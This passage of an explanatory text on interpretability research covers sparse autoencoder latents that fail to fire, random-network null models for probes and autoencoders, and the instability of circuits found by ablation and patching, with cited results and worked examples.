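A latent's mixture can also include a negative amount of a feature that rarely occurs with its main one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry might include a negative amount of a Harry Potter feature. If the latent's encoder weights contained the same mixture, a mention of Harry Potter in an essay on French poetry could stop the latent from firing.

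Nobody knows the correct L0 for a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose choosing the L0 at which the decoder directions overlap least, measured by the average absolute cosine between pairs. In Gemma 2 2B, small sets of latents used as classifiers also performed best at this L0. They conclude that most commonly used sparse autoencoders have too low an L0.

The first-letter results suggest that a single L0 value may not suit every concept. Chanin and colleagues found that Gemma Scope latents had high precision and low recall at low L0, and the reverse at high L0. The lowest L0 gave the best F1 score for rare letters such as Z, while an L0 of around 30 to 50 was best for other letters.

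### Testing latents on similar text

A more direct way to look for misses is to write new text that should make the latent fire. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 passages on which a latent had fired and asked for ten similar ones. Sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which the latent fires. The prompt didn't include the latent's description, so a poor description couldn't distort the result.

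Most latents did well. But of the 1,347 latents with an autointerpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. To check that the new text was similar to the originals, human judges compared the originals with some of the passages on which latents had failed to fire, without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of these passages indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of genuine examples.

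Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in autoencoders with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. Matryoshka autoencoders also became less sensitive as they grew, so resisting absorption did not fully solve the problem. These averages probably overstate sensitivity, because Tian and colleagues excluded latents that fired too rarely or often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. Together, the two filters removed 79% of the latents in the largest autoencoders.

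### How a fixed budget causes misses

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, studied TopK autoencoders, which allow at most k latents to be active at once. They defined sensitivity as the chance that a latent active on a text is also active on its paraphrase. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. They varied k and dictionary size on GPT-2 and looked mainly at "rare" latents, defined as those active on 0.5% to 5% of activations.

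| Active latents allowed (k) | Sensitivity of rare latents | Texts with a near-tie at the cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

Dictionary size made little difference to sensitivity, which averaged between 0.570 and 0.589. As k rose, sensitivity fell even though reconstruction, the usual measure of quality, improved.

Huang and colleagues attribute the misses to crowding at the cutoff, where a latent can drop out of the top k because others score higher. At k = 128, the scores in 128th and 129th place differed by less than 0.01 on more than half the texts, so a small change in wording could reorder them. One latent ranked 128th on a sentence about a band whose music transcends language, and 155th on the paraphrase. Of the active latents closest to the cutoff, 94% dropped out after paraphrasing, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from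 it.

A latent can also turn off because its own score drops below zero, whatever the other latents do. A latent needs a positive score to be active, and when k is large, the kth-highest score is often negative. Weak activations were fragile even in a public JumpReLU autoencoder, which doesn't fix the number of active latents. Paraphrasing eliminated 62% of the activations nearest the threshold and 1.5% of those farthest from it.

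The proposed repair adds a penalty to the training loss. The penalty applies when a latent that was active on the original text doesn't score at least a set margin above the eight latents just below the cutoff on the paraphrase. On 1,712 new pairs of texts, this raised the sensitivity of rare latents from 0.467 to 0.555 and barely changed reconstruction. On Qwen2.5-1.5B the gain was 1.7 percentage points, and on Gemma 2 9B sensitivity fell by 0.8 points, which is within the noise.

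Even on GPT-2, the repaired latents missed almost half of the paraphrases, and part of the gain may come from latents firing more often overall. In a separate comparison, the repair raised the share of rare latents that stayed active on the true paraphrase from 69.0% to 75.5%, but it also raised the share active on a paraphrase of an unrelated text from 45.2% to 50.7%. Huang and colleagues report that another check found few false alarms on unrelated text, which is hard to reconcile with this comparison.

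There is also reason for caution about the absolute figures. The autoencoders were trained on activations from single tokens but tested on activations averaged over a whole text. The paper reports two sensitivities, 0.585 and 0.454, for what looks like the same unrepaired setup, and the gap between them is larger than the repair's effect. The results also leave out about three-quarters of the latents that ever fired, because these fired too infrequently to count even as "rare".

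Tian and colleagues found the opposite effect of L0, with sensitivity slightly higher when more latents were active. This is probably because they started mostly from passages where a latent fired strongly, while Huang and colleagues counted every activation, however weak. Allowing more active latents adds many weak activations, which are the most easily lost.

### Adding an adjective

Latents active on a noun can also switch off when an adjective comes before it, even though a yellow shovel, for example, is still a shovel. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tested this with 200 nouns and up to five adjectives each. Typically, between 20% and 60% of the latents active on the bare noun switched off, and the share grew with the number of adjectives.

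Absorption could explain some of this, if "yellow shovel" had a latent of its own. But Matryoshka autoencoders showed broadly the same pattern, so Bolik and colleagues think there must be other causes. Some of the changes may be correct, because the count includes every latent active on the noun, whatever it represents. For example, a latent for "a noun right after *a*" should switch off when an adjective comes between them.

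### When a latent is silent

The higher a latent's recall, the more its failure to fire counts as evidence that the concept is absent. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a conversation involves deception, and has a "deception" latent that never fires when deception is absent. If the latent fires in 90% of deceptive conversations, its failure to fire lowers the chance to about 1%. If it fires in only half of them, the chance is still about 5%. Without a measured recall, the auditor can't tell how far to lower the estimate.

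Checking more text may not help, because absorption is systematic. The S latent in the example above would fail to fire on "short" every time. Similarly, a general latent for deception could never fire during a conversation about tax fraud if tax fraud had its own latent. An auditor should therefore measure recall separately on specific kinds of deception, especially common ones, which are the most likely to have their own latents.

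Looking beyond the single latent also helps. When another latent has absorbed a concept, the activation still contains the information, and adding up all the active latents' contributions along the concept's direction can recover it. Auditors can also use a linear probe. In the first-letter tests, no autoencoder's latents matched the probes' F1 scores. But both methods work only for concepts the auditor already thought to look for.

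## Would the tool report the same thing where there is nothing to find?

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They ran a standard analysis, which divides the scan into small blocks called voxels and tests whether the signal in each differs between photographs and rest. Sixteen of the 8,064 voxels passed the test, and a cluster of them lay in the salmon's brain cavity.

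The test had a false-positive rate of 0.1% per voxel, so 8,064 tests should give about eight false positives by chance. Neighboring voxels tend to vary together, so false positives clump into what look like active regions. The usual remedy is to make each test stricter as the number of tests grows. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable overall error rate by the number of tests, so keeping the chance of any false positive at 5% would require a threshold of 0.05/8,064, or about 0.0006%, for each voxel. Bennett and colleagues used two less strict corrections, and no active voxels remained. In a longer journal version, they surveyed studies from 2008 in five neuroscience journals. Depending on the journal, between a quarter and 40% of the studies had not corrected for the number of tests.

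Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on AI models has the same problem in a more stubborn form. They call it a "dead salmon" when a full analysis of a system known to lack the relevant mechanism still produces an explanation. Their simplest example uses BERT, an early language model, with all its weights replaced by random numbers. They ran 300 film-review sentences through it and checked whether the main axes of variation at each layer correlated with the reviewer's opinion. Some did at the usual 5% threshold, and a simple probe also scored above chance. Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations, but it doesn't help when a tool's result in a trained network is far above chance yet no better than its result in a random one.

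### Comparing with a null model

Researchers test this by applying the same tool to the real network and to a null model, such as a copy with random weights. Beating the null model is much harder than beating random guessing, because a network with random weights still carries a lot of information about its input. For instance, it gives every word its own vector, so a probe can learn which vectors belong to "awful" and "wonderful" even though the network has learned nothing about either word.

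Méloux and colleagues turn the comparison into a statistical test. They build B null models, such as 100 copies of the network with different random weights, and apply the tool to each. If T is the tool's score on the real network, then

p = (1 + number of null models that score T or higher) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks matched the trained one, p would be (3 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.04. Adding 1 to both numbers keeps the false-positive rate at or below the chosen threshold, however few random networks there are. Twenty are enough to reach p < 0.05 if none of them matches the trained network, since 1/21 is about 0.048.

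The researchers tried this on three probing tasks. In the first, linear probes predicted from BERT's activations whether a film review was positive. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but they weren't significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 random copies of BERT. Their accuracy was therefore poor evidence that BERT represents sentiment. The result doesn't prove that BERT lacks such a representation, and probes on its later layers did score somewhat higher than those on the random copies.

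In the second task, the probes predicted parts of speech, and the middle layers were the only ones where they did better than on random networks. The other layers also contain part-of-speech information. Much of it is already in the embeddings, the vectors that tokens start with, and survives a pass through random layers.

The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160M. The researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomized only the layers. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the end of the network. The trained layers therefore do add spatial information, but much of what a probe finds in them was already in the embeddings, which a comparison with guessing would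 not have shown.

As these tasks show, the choice of null model determines the question that the test answers.

| Null model | Question it answers |
| --- | --- |
| All weights random | Did training produce the result at all? |
| Trained embeddings, random layers | Do the layers add anything to the embeddings? |
| One block of layers random | Does the result depend on what that block learned? |
| Partly trained network | Had the result already appeared earlier in training? |
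| Shuffled labels | Could the probe do as well with meaningless labels? |

### Earlier checks on saliency maps and probes

Researchers who study image classifiers used null models before sparse autoencoders became popular. One of their tools is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to the classifier's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and redrew the maps at each stage. The saliency methods Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced almost the same maps no matter how many layers were random. Their maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines objects without using a classifier. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test because their maps changed.

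The researchers also trained classifiers on shuffled labels. These networks memorized their training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Some methods still produced maps that an analyst could have mistaken for legitimate ones, with the outline of a handwritten digit clearly visible. Looking at the maps was therefore a poor check on the methods. In maps from a method called integrated gradients, a bird remained recognizable after the researchers randomized many layers, although the pattern of positive and negative values was no longer related to the original.

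The result of such a test can depend on the images as well as the method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes a version with two objects in each image, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determines the right answer. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test, because its maps highlighted the relevant object and looked different from the maps it produced for a random network.

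For probes, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, randomized the labels instead of the network. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. Nothing about grammar predicts such labels, so a probe can learn them only by memorizing words. They then defined

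selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe (Hewitt and Liang) | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. But the large nonlinear probe could learn nearly any labeling of words, so its accuracy is weak evidence about how ELMo represents grammar. Even the linear probe memorized a good deal. Shrinking the nonlinear probes made them more selective. Dropout, a common way to restrain a network by switching off random units during training, did not reliably do so.

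Judging probes by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes the identity of each word easier to read, which helps a probe that memorizes.

Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as a baseline for probes in their 2026 survey. One objection, from Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), is that the best solution to a control task is a lookup table, which returns the label a word had in training and guesses the most common label for new words. Real parts of speech are harder to predict because they depend on context, since "love", for example, can be a noun or a verb. The two tasks are therefore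 different kinds of problem, which makes the gap between a probe's accuracies on them hard to interpret.

The other objection is that control accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe. Hewitt and Liang assumed that only the probe could learn the random labels, but *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the same control task dropped substantially with a random network. Low selectivity could therefore mean that a probe is too flexible, or that the layer it reads makes words unusually easy to identify.

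### Sparse autoencoders on untrained models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the random-network test to sparse autoencoders. They trained TopK autoencoders on several versions of each of a set of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One version was the trained model, and another was the model before any training. In two more, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread, keeping the trained embeddings in one version and replacing them in the other. As a control, they also fed the trained model random noise in place of its embeddings, drawing new noise each time a token appeared so that no token had a consistent vector.

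For each autoencoder, a language model described 100 randomly chosen latents. It then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones where the latent fired. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. Explained variance was also far closer between the trained and randomized versions than between either and the noise control. The gap in interpretability scores between the trained and randomized versions was wider in the smaller models. This may explain why Bricken and colleagues found a difference in scores when they compared trained and random one-layer transformers in 2023.

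One measure that separated the two kinds of network was how many different tokens a latent fires on. Take the passages on which a latent fires most strongly, and let pₜ be the share of its total activation that falls on token t. The entropy

−Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

is 0 if the latent fires only on one token, such as "the", and 3 if it fires equally on eight different tokens. In trained models, the average entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represented more abstract concepts. In randomized models it was generally lower and did not rise, so their latents mostly detected one or a few particular tokens. High entropy is not enough by itself, however. The noise control had it too, because its latents fired on all sorts of tokens for no reason.

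Reproducibility across seeds also distinguished trained networks from random ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found that autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights had high interpretability scores but did not learn the same latents from different seeds. On the trained GPT-2, most latents recurred across seeds.

Heap and colleagues offer two possible reasons why a random network gives such readable latents. The first is that the structure comes from the text. Most words are rare, so any passage uses only a small part of the vocabulary. Suppose an input vector is a sum of a few directions out of many, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z is a list that is mostly zeros. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

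Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed from D to WD, but the list z is the same and still mostly zeros. A sparse autoencoder can therefore find the same sparse structure after a random layer as before it. This calculation leaves out the nonlinear steps in a real network's layers.

The second reason is that random networks may add sparse structure of their own. When the researchers passed artificial data and word vectors through a small random network, sparse autoencoders could often represent the outputs more sparsely than the inputs, even when the input was pure noise. The researchers leave open which of the two effects matters more in transformers.

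If the first explanation is right, the labels on a random network's latents can be accurate. A latent labeled "fires on the word *the*" may do exactly that, because the random network keeps that word distinct from others. But it would be wrong to conclude that the model learned the concept during training. The explanation also fits a result on chess, where Karvonen and colleagues found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. As Heap and colleagues note, many concepts in language are tied to rare words, but a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare or tied to any single move.

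### Recovering features that are known in advance

A random network shows what a tool reports when there is little to find. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) also tested the opposite case, where the features to be found were known. The researchers drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features, and made each artificial activation by adding about 20 of them, each with a random strength. They then trained four types of autoencoder with as many latents as true features and 20 active at once, and measured how closely the nearest latent matched each true feature.

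In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four types of sparse autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, and the other three recovered almost none, though they still explained around 67% of the variance. BatchTopK had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for 3 of the 3,200 features. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on every activation, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

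This test is much harder than the synthetic experiment described earlier, in which BatchTopK recovered 50 features exactly. It may also be harder than the real problem, because it has 20 active features in 100 dimensions, or one for every five. The researchers' main autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B had 160 active latents in 2,304 dimensions, or one for every 14, although nobody knows how many features are active in the model itself. But the artificial features occurred independently, while real ones are often correlated, which leads to the problems of absorption and hedging.

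The researchers also checked their result on data with correlated features, using SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. Its recovery score is the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its nearest latent.

| Type (20 active latents) | Explained variance | Recovery score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 |
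| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 |

Explained variance put the four types in the right order here, so it carries some information about recovery, but it is a poor guide to the level of recovery. With an explained variance of 0.8, the cosine between each feature and its closest latent averaged only 0.32.

### Freezing part of the autoencoder

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with partly random ones. Heap and colleagues had randomized the language model and trained the autoencoder normally, but Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomized part of the autoencoder, in three ways. A frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions, and only the encoder learns. With a frozen encoder, the weights that determine how strongly each latent responds to an activation stay random, while the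 thresholds and the decoder learn. A soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. They reasoned that if the standard tests measure whether an autoencoder has learned meaningful features, the fully trained autoencoders should score much better.

They compared these baselines with fully trained autoencoders on four tests. The first two were explained variance and autointerpretability. The third, sparse probing, picks the single latent that best separates examples with a concept from examples without it, then measures how accurately that latent classifies new examples. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. In the fourth, causal editing, researchers swap some of the latents active on "Paris" for those active on "Tokyo" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still has its people speaking French.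 The score averages how well the edit changes the intended fact and how well it leaves other facts alone.

| BatchTopK autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

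Autointerpretability scores averaged 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the one with a soft-frozen decoder. With a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents still scored above 0.7. Some latents in the baselines had quite abstract descriptions, such as words for kindness and other good qualities in people. TopK, which had done well on the artificial data, showed the same pattern on real activations, with the frozen versions close behind the trained one.

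No single baseline tested by Korznikov and colleagues does as well as full training on every measure, so their claim that the baselines "match" fully trained autoencoders is too strong. Their headline comparison takes the best baseline for each test, so the sparse probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen one. Across 30 comparisons covering two models, full training was significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, in 21 on sparse probing and in 20 on causal editing. It may not have been significantly better in the rest because each average covers only three seeds. Full training also had a clearer lead when the probe could use five latents instead of one (0.849, compared with 0.797 for the best baseline). Still, the differences are much smaller than one would expect if the scores mainly reflected learned features.

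In some settings, the editing test also has little power to tell the versions apart. At layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would completely fail the first part of the test and completely pass the second. The near-equal scores suggest that no version could edit the facts well, so they are only weak evidence that the versions are equally good.

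### Why random directions score so well

Part of the explanation is that there are too many tests, as in the salmon study. The autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B had 73,728 latents, and sparse probing picks the best one for each concept. Among so many, some will track sentiment or programming language fairly well by luck. The test examples are new, so this is more than overfitting. A random direction can have a real correlation with a concept even though it wasn't learned in training.

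The encoder isn't frozen, so it can also learn to compensate for the random decoder. There are so many ways to combine 73,728 random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions that the encoder can learn which 160 add up to something close to the original activation. Korznikov and colleagues think this is what happens, but they have not confirmed it. The encoder also determines when each latent fires, so a latent can become a good detector of a concept while its decoder direction stays random.

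The soft-frozen decoder leaves more room for learning than its name suggests. Let r be a latent's random starting direction and f the direction of some feature, each of length 1. In 2,304 dimensions, their cosine is typically around 0.02. But the constraint allows training to move the latent to

0.8r + 0.6f

This direction has length √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1, and its cosine with the feature is about 0.6, roughly 30 times the typical value for a random direction. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that the chance that any latent can line up exactly with a given feature is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵, but a latent can be useful without lining up exactly. When they tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which reduces the largest possible cosine with the feature to about 0.31, the causal editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681 and the sparse probing score from 0.659 to 0.637. These declines are small,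 so learned directions can't explain all of the baseline's success.

The researchers suspect that ordinary autoencoders also learn "lazily", by making small adjustments to their random starting directions. In one training run, explained variance reached 0.80 after only 5% of training, close to its final value of 0.86, while most of the directions had barely moved. Comparing runs with different seeds suggests that this is not the full explanation. If latents from two runs kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with their unrelated random starts, and both moved as far as that allowed toward the same feature, their cosine with each other would be only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Yet about three-quarters of the latents in Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 autoencoders matched a latent in a typical second run with a cosine of 0.7 or above, so they must have moved a long way from where they started.

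A test that can't separate trained latents from random ones is weak, but the latents may still be meaningful. Heap and colleagues do not claim that sparse autoencoders miss what a model has learned, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines alongside any new type of autoencoder and reporting the gap on each test. A large gap would be better evidence of learned features than a high score.

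### Explanations as statistical estimates

Méloux and colleagues want to extend this practice to the whole field. They propose treating an explanation as an estimate, like the estimated effect of a drug in a clinical trial, which researchers report with a margin of error and compare with a placebo. On this view, an explanation is a simplified model that answers certain questions about the network. Researchers should state which questions it is meant to answer, what kinds of explanation they considered and how they measure error. The best explanation e is then the one that minimizes

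L(e) = average over the questions of D(network's answer, e's answer)

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. For a linear probe, each question is the correct label for one input, the permitted explanations are linear classifiers, and D counts mistakes.

A finding can go wrong in at least four ways. The estimate may be noisy, for example changing with the random seed. Even the best explanation the method allows may fit badly. Several incompatible explanations may fit equally well. Or the researchers may not have measured what they claim, for example if they conclude that the network computes a concept because a probe can read it. Ordinary statistics help mainly with the first problem, and null models with the last.

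Méloux and colleagues consider the third problem, which statisticians call non-identifiability, to be the deepest. More data doesn't solve it, because the competing explanations would fit the new data equally well. They advise researchers to report every explanation that fits. For sparse autoencoders, this could mean publishing the latents from several runs instead of one. Circuit discovery, which looks for the parts of a network responsible for a behavior, has the same problem, because small changes in method can produce a different circuit.

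One objection is that better tools would make these statistical methods unnecessary. Méloux and colleagues reply that many of the improvements proposed so far, such as limits on a probe's flexibility and random baselines, are themselves statistical remedies that researchers have introduced case by case. Another objection is that a network runs one particular algorithm, which researchers should aim to find. They reply that finding the true algorithm requires evidence that rules out the others, so the question of identifiability arises either way.

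The computing time these tests need depends on the tool. For probes, Méloux and colleagues argue that the tests need little, because researchers can reuse saved activations and some null models need only one additional pass through the network. Sparse autoencoders need much more, because researchers must train a new one for each random network. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end processor to train each of theirs, so a test with 20 null models would take around 240 hours for a single layer of a small model.

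The proposal also exempts exploratory work. A researcher can browse latents for hypotheses without a null model, but would need one before claiming that a latent shows something the model has learned.

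## Does intervening on the model settle whether a finding is real?

Intervening on a model only partly settles whether a finding is real. An intervention can show that something inside a model affects its behavior, which a probe cannot do. But researchers can get different answers from the same model by intervening in slightly different ways, and incompatible explanations can pass the same test.

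Researchers need intervention tests because a model can contain information that it doesn't use. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) cites a model in which a linear probe can detect moral framing from the activations, although the framing has no measurable effect on the model's verdicts.

### Changing an activation

Ablation removes the information in an activation, patching replaces the activation with one from another input, and steering adds a chosen vector to it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains patching with an example. A researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activation of one component. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces that component's activation with the saved one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling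 where a landmark is.

Researchers who ablate a component must choose what replaces its original activation, such as zeros, the component's average activation over many inputs, or its activation on one other input, which is called resampling. Zeros can push the model into a state it never normally reaches, so a change in behavior may only reflect that disruption. Averages and resampled activations stay closer to normal, and they preserve whatever the inputs have in common, such as the fact that the next word should be a name.

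### Circuits and their scores

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that accounts for its behavior on one task. The best-known example is the circuit GPT-2 small uses to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". In 2023, Wang and colleagues traced this behavior to a set of attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention module. Some heads pass on a signal about which name to ignore, and later heads copy the other name.

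To test the circuit, they ablated everything outside it and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name survived. A model gives every possible next token a raw score called a logit, and the preference is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". The circuit's faithfulness is then

100% × (preference with the rest ablated) / (preference of the full model)

Wang and colleagues ablated with average activations and got a score of 87%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with small changes in method. Resampled activations gave lower scores than averages. Ablating individual connections instead of whole components raised the median score well above 100%, although this version best matched the circuit Wang and colleagues described.

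The score also depended on whether the researcher averaged across prompts before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's preference is 1 on one prompt and 5 on another, and the circuit's preferences are 2 and 4. Both average 3, so the circuit scores 100% if the researcher averages first. Calculating a percentage for each prompt instead gives 200% and 80%, which average 140%. On the name task, Miller and colleagues also got much higher scores by averaging percentages. The scores for individual prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so a circuit could have a good average score without matching the model on many prompts.

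Some of these choices change what a test measures as well as its score. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that reports what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Resampling the connection's value from another input leaves that information intact, so the connection seems unnecessary, while replacing the value with zeros destroys the information and makes the connection seem essential. An earlier study had tested three automatic search methods, all based on resampling, against an answer key that assumed zeros, and none had fully recovered the circuit. When the key also assumed resampling, all three recovered it perfectly.

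### Finding circuits automatically

GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, or edges, between its components. An exact test takes two runs of the model per edge and prompt, so 100 prompts would need about 6.5 million runs. Edge attribution patching, or EAP, replaces these runs with an estimate:

effect ≈ (patched activation − original activation) · gradient

The gradient measures how fast the output changes as the activation starts to move. The estimate is accurate if the output keeps changing at that rate, but it can be badly wrong otherwise. Suppose the output is the activation a or 1, whichever is smaller, and the patch changes a from 3 to 0. The output falls from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1. But the output is flat at a = 3, so the gradient and the estimate are both 0. A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two states. The gradient is 1 for the last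 third of the way, so its average is 1/3 and the estimate is −3 × 1/3 = −1, which is correct. The search then averages each edge's estimates over many prompts and keeps the edges with the largest effects.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested whether this procedure finds the same circuit when repeated. They first measured exact effects in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its average. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the average. Some of the variation is real, because an edge can matter more for one prompt than for another, and EAP's approximation adds more.

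They then drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, allowing repeats, and ran EAP-IG on each. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of edges the circuits shared by the number found in at least one of them. Two circuits of 20 edges each that share 14 would have an overlap of 14/26, or 0.54. They also measured circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

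| Task | Model | Average overlap | Circuit error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing the right name | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Choosing the right name | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Making verb agree with subject | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Making verb agree with subject | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Giving a later year | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.42 | 0.21 |

The circuit with perfect overlap seems to have had only one edge, so its score is weaker evidence of stability than it appears. Two of the Llama circuits disagreed with the full model on most prompts, so they were poor explanations whether or not they were stable. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, which only the one-edge circuit reaches.

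Averaged over all models and tasks, the overlap was 0.56 for resampled data, 0.79 for newly generated prompts and 0.80 for paraphrases. Oddly, reusing the same prompts disturbed the circuits more than replacing them did. The Llama name circuit's error was also 0.66 with resampled data but only 0.15 with new prompts, so the setups probably differed in other ways too.

Changing the search settings had a larger effect. The researchers compared seven configurations on the chat version of Llama, using a task where the model has to give a later year. One configuration found a circuit of 10 edges and another found one of 28. The two circuits shared only three edges, an overlap of 0.086. Their circuit errors were 0.20 and 0.19, so there was almost no reason to prefer either on the usual measure of quality.

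The researchers also varied the patch by adding random noise to the input, with strengths from 0.01 to 5. The circuits changed with the strength of the noise, and their overlap varied most at a strength of around 0.2. Even so, when the researchers varied many settings at once in GPT-2 small, 330 searches together selected only 464 of the 32,491 edges. A handful of those appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, so these edges are better supported than any single circuit.

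### Several explanations that all pass

More data and better approximations should make circuits more stable, but they may not lead to a single answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check every candidate circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler steps, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

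The researchers removed different parts of the network and found 85 circuits that still gave every answer correctly. For each circuit, they looked for ways to label its neurons with logical steps that matched the neurons' activity. They found an average of 536 labelings per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that could carry out its steps. They then patched those neurons and checked whether the output changed exactly as the algorithm predicted. They tried two algorithms, and both passed perfectly, fitting the network in a total of 159 different ways.

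The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of labeled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. Keeping only the simplest explanations still left more than one.

Language models differ from these networks in almost every way, and nobody can list all the circuits in one. But the researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why. Every one of these explanations passed its test without error, so a perfect score doesn't show that an explanation is the only one that fits.

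### Patching a single direction

Researchers who think a model stores a feature as a direction often want to patch only that direction. They can find one with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching along it produces the desired output. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching along the trained direction can produce that output for the wrong reason.

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x. It computes three hidden numbers, h = (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The first number changes with the input but has no connection to the output. The second is dormant, which means that it would affect the output but is always 0. Only the third carries the signal. Now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves out the third number altogether:

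1. The two activations are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1).
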